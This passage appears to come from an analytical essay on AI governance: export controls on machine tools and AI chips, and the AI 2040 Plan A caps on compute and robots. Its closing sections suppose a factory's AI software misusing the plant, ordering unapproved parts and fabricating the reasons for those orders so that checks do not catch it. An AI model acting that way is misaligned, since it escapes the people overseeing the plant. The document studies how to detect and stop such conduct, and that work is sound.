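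Controlled tools have still reached forbidden users. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold large computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became known because an employee of a trading company that helped arrange it wrote to the Western committee in charge of the controls. The Japanese firm Mitutoyo exported precision measuring machines to SCOPE's machine shop in Malaysia without the required licence, and IAEA inspectors later found one in Libya. Since 2022, journalists and researchers have traced Japanese, German and Taiwanese machine tools to Russian arms plants. Some plants bought the tools legally before sanctions began, and others got them through intermediaries.

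These are only the failures that somebody discovered. It is hard to tell how many illegal sales the locks and licences have prevented, because prevented sales leave little trace. But the Toshiba case fits the fraud records, where a tip from an insider exposed what the official checks had missed.

A relocation lock is meant to stop machine tools from being smuggled, so it would not be triggered if an AI system began cutting unapproved parts on tools that stayed in place. The maker's service engineers might do more good, since they visit the plant and can see what is on the machine.

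### Export controls on AI chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company has been able to rent the same chips in another country's data centre. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a rule of 16 November 2026 meant to close this gap. Data centres abroad that serve companies from countries including China, Russia and Iran must identify the end users. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because the government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is interim, so the details may still change.

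The rule responds to physical diversion as well as renting. Tang reports that a Singapore-based company that provides computing to Chinese customers is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chips are small and valuable, so a seller can lose track of them more easily than of a milling machine weighing several tons. But training large models takes a great many chips, and a building full of them needs a lot of power and cooling.

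Willingness to enforce these controls also varies. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips. The ban on the most advanced chips remains, but the chip industry has a strong interest in narrowing it.

A data centre can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer's AI is doing. If it ran the software for a factory, its client would be an ordinary manufacturer, and its records might look normal even if the software began to misuse the plant.

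### The limits proposed in AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, is the most detailed proposal for limiting robots and computing together. It is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

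The agreement starts with chips. Designers and manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and the large power use of data centres, then move nearly all of them to sites that both sides could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a dangerously capable AI. The monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the equipment's initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, and says it would add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

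According to the extracts in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that outsiders could monitor. They would also limit the production of robots and computing to fourfold growth a year. In 2032, the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots, and firms would trade permits at around $200,000 per robot.

The cap of a fourfold increase each year allows a doubling every six months. Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories would take about a year to double, and Binder's about 1.2 years, so the cap would not slow either of them at first. It would matter only if growth was much faster than those estimates. The high permit price implies that the group expects such growth. 80,000 Hours gives a cap of one doubling a year, apparently for the whole economy, which may grow more slowly than the number of robots. If that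 limit applied to robots too, it would be close to the rate Davidson and Hadshar predict without any cap.

In Davidson and Hadshar's example, a humanoid pays for itself in five months. Adding a $200,000 permit to its $100,000 cost would raise that to 15 months. A firm would still buy a robot that lasted several years, which supports the reviewer's view that the real permit price would be higher. At $200,000 each, 80 million permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American, close to the $45,000 payment to citizens that the plan includes for 2032. Such payments could make the cap popular, but they would also tempt a government to sell more permits.

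The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number of robots each country already had. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. A broad definition would include millions of robot vacuum cleaners, while a narrow one might leave out Drexler's simple machines, even if they replaced a whole workforce. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

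Tracking robots would probably be harder than tracking chips. A data centre needs a large power supply in one place, but a firm can spread robots across many ordinary buildings. If robots went missing at the 1.5% rate the group expects for chips, 1.2 million of the 80 million would be missing. RAND researchers who studied robots with very capable AI found no straightforward way to regulate the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

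Davidson criticises the plan for what would happen if the agreement failed. The plan lets computing grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He calculates that a race starting in 2040 would therefore move about 600 times faster than one starting around 2030, when the pause begins. To prevent such a race, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its new ones in Canada, where the rival country could destroy them. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival.

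Davidson argues that destroying the data centres would not be enough, because a large population of robots could quickly build new chip factories and then new data centres. The plan therefore has each side threaten the other's robots and chip factories too. Carrying out that threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and he doubts any government would do it, or do it within days. He leans towards banning new computing capacity at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Countries could add hardware later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to give up hardware they already had.

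This is the most serious objection for physical production, because it means that a cap on robots also limits how fast a broken agreement could become dangerous. The group had considered the problem before publication. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious danger and both monitoring and the threat of destruction are reliable. His reply doesn't show that governments would meet these conditions.

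Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that capping computing and robots amounts to central planning by a small elite. He also thinks the plan moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace nearly all workers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that each country would regulate its own firms and that tradable permits would let the market decide who uses the robots. This answers the objection about a single planner fairly well, though somebody would still have to set the overall cap. The reply on robots is weaker. It suggests that Krier doesn't believe in superintelligence, but someone could expect very capable AI and still doubt, as Lee does, that robot hands and repairs will improve quickly.

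Another worry is surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chip controls would apply to a few chip factories and large data centres, and would not affect consumer devices unless their output approached twice the current level. Controls on robots would be harder to limit in this way, because many robots would work in small firms and homes.

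The group itself gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Stopping production and noticing its purpose

Magnets and data-centre chips offer the best chance of stopping production, but only where the buyer depends on another country for them. Plan A's coded messages would act fastest, since chips already in use would stop working. Cutting off magnets or reducers would stop new robots from being built but leave existing ones running until they wore out. Electricity, buildings and machine tools are more useful for detecting production, because they can show that somebody is building a very large factory well before it opens. A government would then need another way to intervene.

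None of these checks fully replaces the cleaner and the storeman in the pump-housing plant. A licence official who asks what an order is for is fairly close to the storeman, but sees only the application, and usually only once. A machine-tool engineer is closer to the cleaner, but may not visit a plant with reliable machines for months. Inspectors in Plan A's zones could fill both roles if they arrived on random days with a list of what the plant had declared, as nuclear inspectors do at Tokai.

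Inspectors could also compare purchases with output. Denain and Rivière's figures imply about 22 precision reducers per humanoid. Suppose a factory receives 220,000 reducers in a year, enough for 10,000 robots, and reports making 9,000. That leaves 22,000. If scrap and repairs account for half of them, the factory must show inspectors where the other 11,000 are, because that is enough for 500 undeclared robots.

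This check would need the supplier's delivery records as well as the factory's own accounts, and it would detect only undeclared robots. It would not reveal whether the declared robots carried dangerous software, or whether robots in a different factory had begun to make weapons from ordinary steel. To find those problems, somebody would have to inspect the software or the product.

### How long the controls would last

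Shortages attract new suppliers. McKinsey's article is partly for firms considering making scarce robot parts, and it describes one large supplier that signed three agreements in five months to provide humanoid actuators. Reducer makers could also expand their output many times over, so a chokepoint in reducers might last only a few years. A government that used it to block production would give buyers another reason to find new suppliers. Leading-edge chips and rare-earth processing would probably take longer to replicate, because both need expensive plants and extensive experience.

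Firms can also stockpile parts, though fast growth uses up a stockpile quickly. A reserve that would last six months at today's rate of production would last about four and a half months if production doubled every six months. Stocks of finished machines are a bigger problem for controls, because a country with millions of working robots and good machine tools could use them to make the missing part. Controls would therefore be much more effective before an industrial explosion than during one.

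Manufacturers can also redesign robots to avoid scarce parts. A robot maker short of strain-wave drives might accept heavier wrists, and one short of magnets might use larger motors without rare earths. Each change takes time and reduces performance, so controls on parts can delay production even where they can't prevent it. Drexler's simple machines would avoid such controls more completely, although a factory full of them would still need motors, controllers and a site.

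### A lawful buyer whose systems misbehave

Export controls are meant to keep goods away from the wrong buyer. In many accounts of AI takeover, the buyer is a lawful manufacturer with a valid licence, and the danger comes from its own software. Its orders would go to the right address, its relocation locks would not engage, and it might even be inside a monitored zone. Its purchases could be ordinary, as SCOPE's aluminium was.

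Limits on quantity, such as a cap on robots, would still help because they restrict what a misbehaving system could use, whether the buyer is honest or dishonest. Chips that need coded messages to keep running would also work against a lawful owner, provided that the sender had a reason to stop sending them. Someone would first have to notice a problem, so an outside switch can't replace people who understand what the plant is doing.

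The firm is better placed than any government to ask why its orders have changed. It could require a person in its purchasing office to approve any material or part that the plant had never bought, and to refuse if the explanation made no sense. That would restore some of the storeman's role at little cost. The purchasing officer would need product plans and delivery records that the production system couldn't edit, since otherwise the same software could write both the order and the reason for it.
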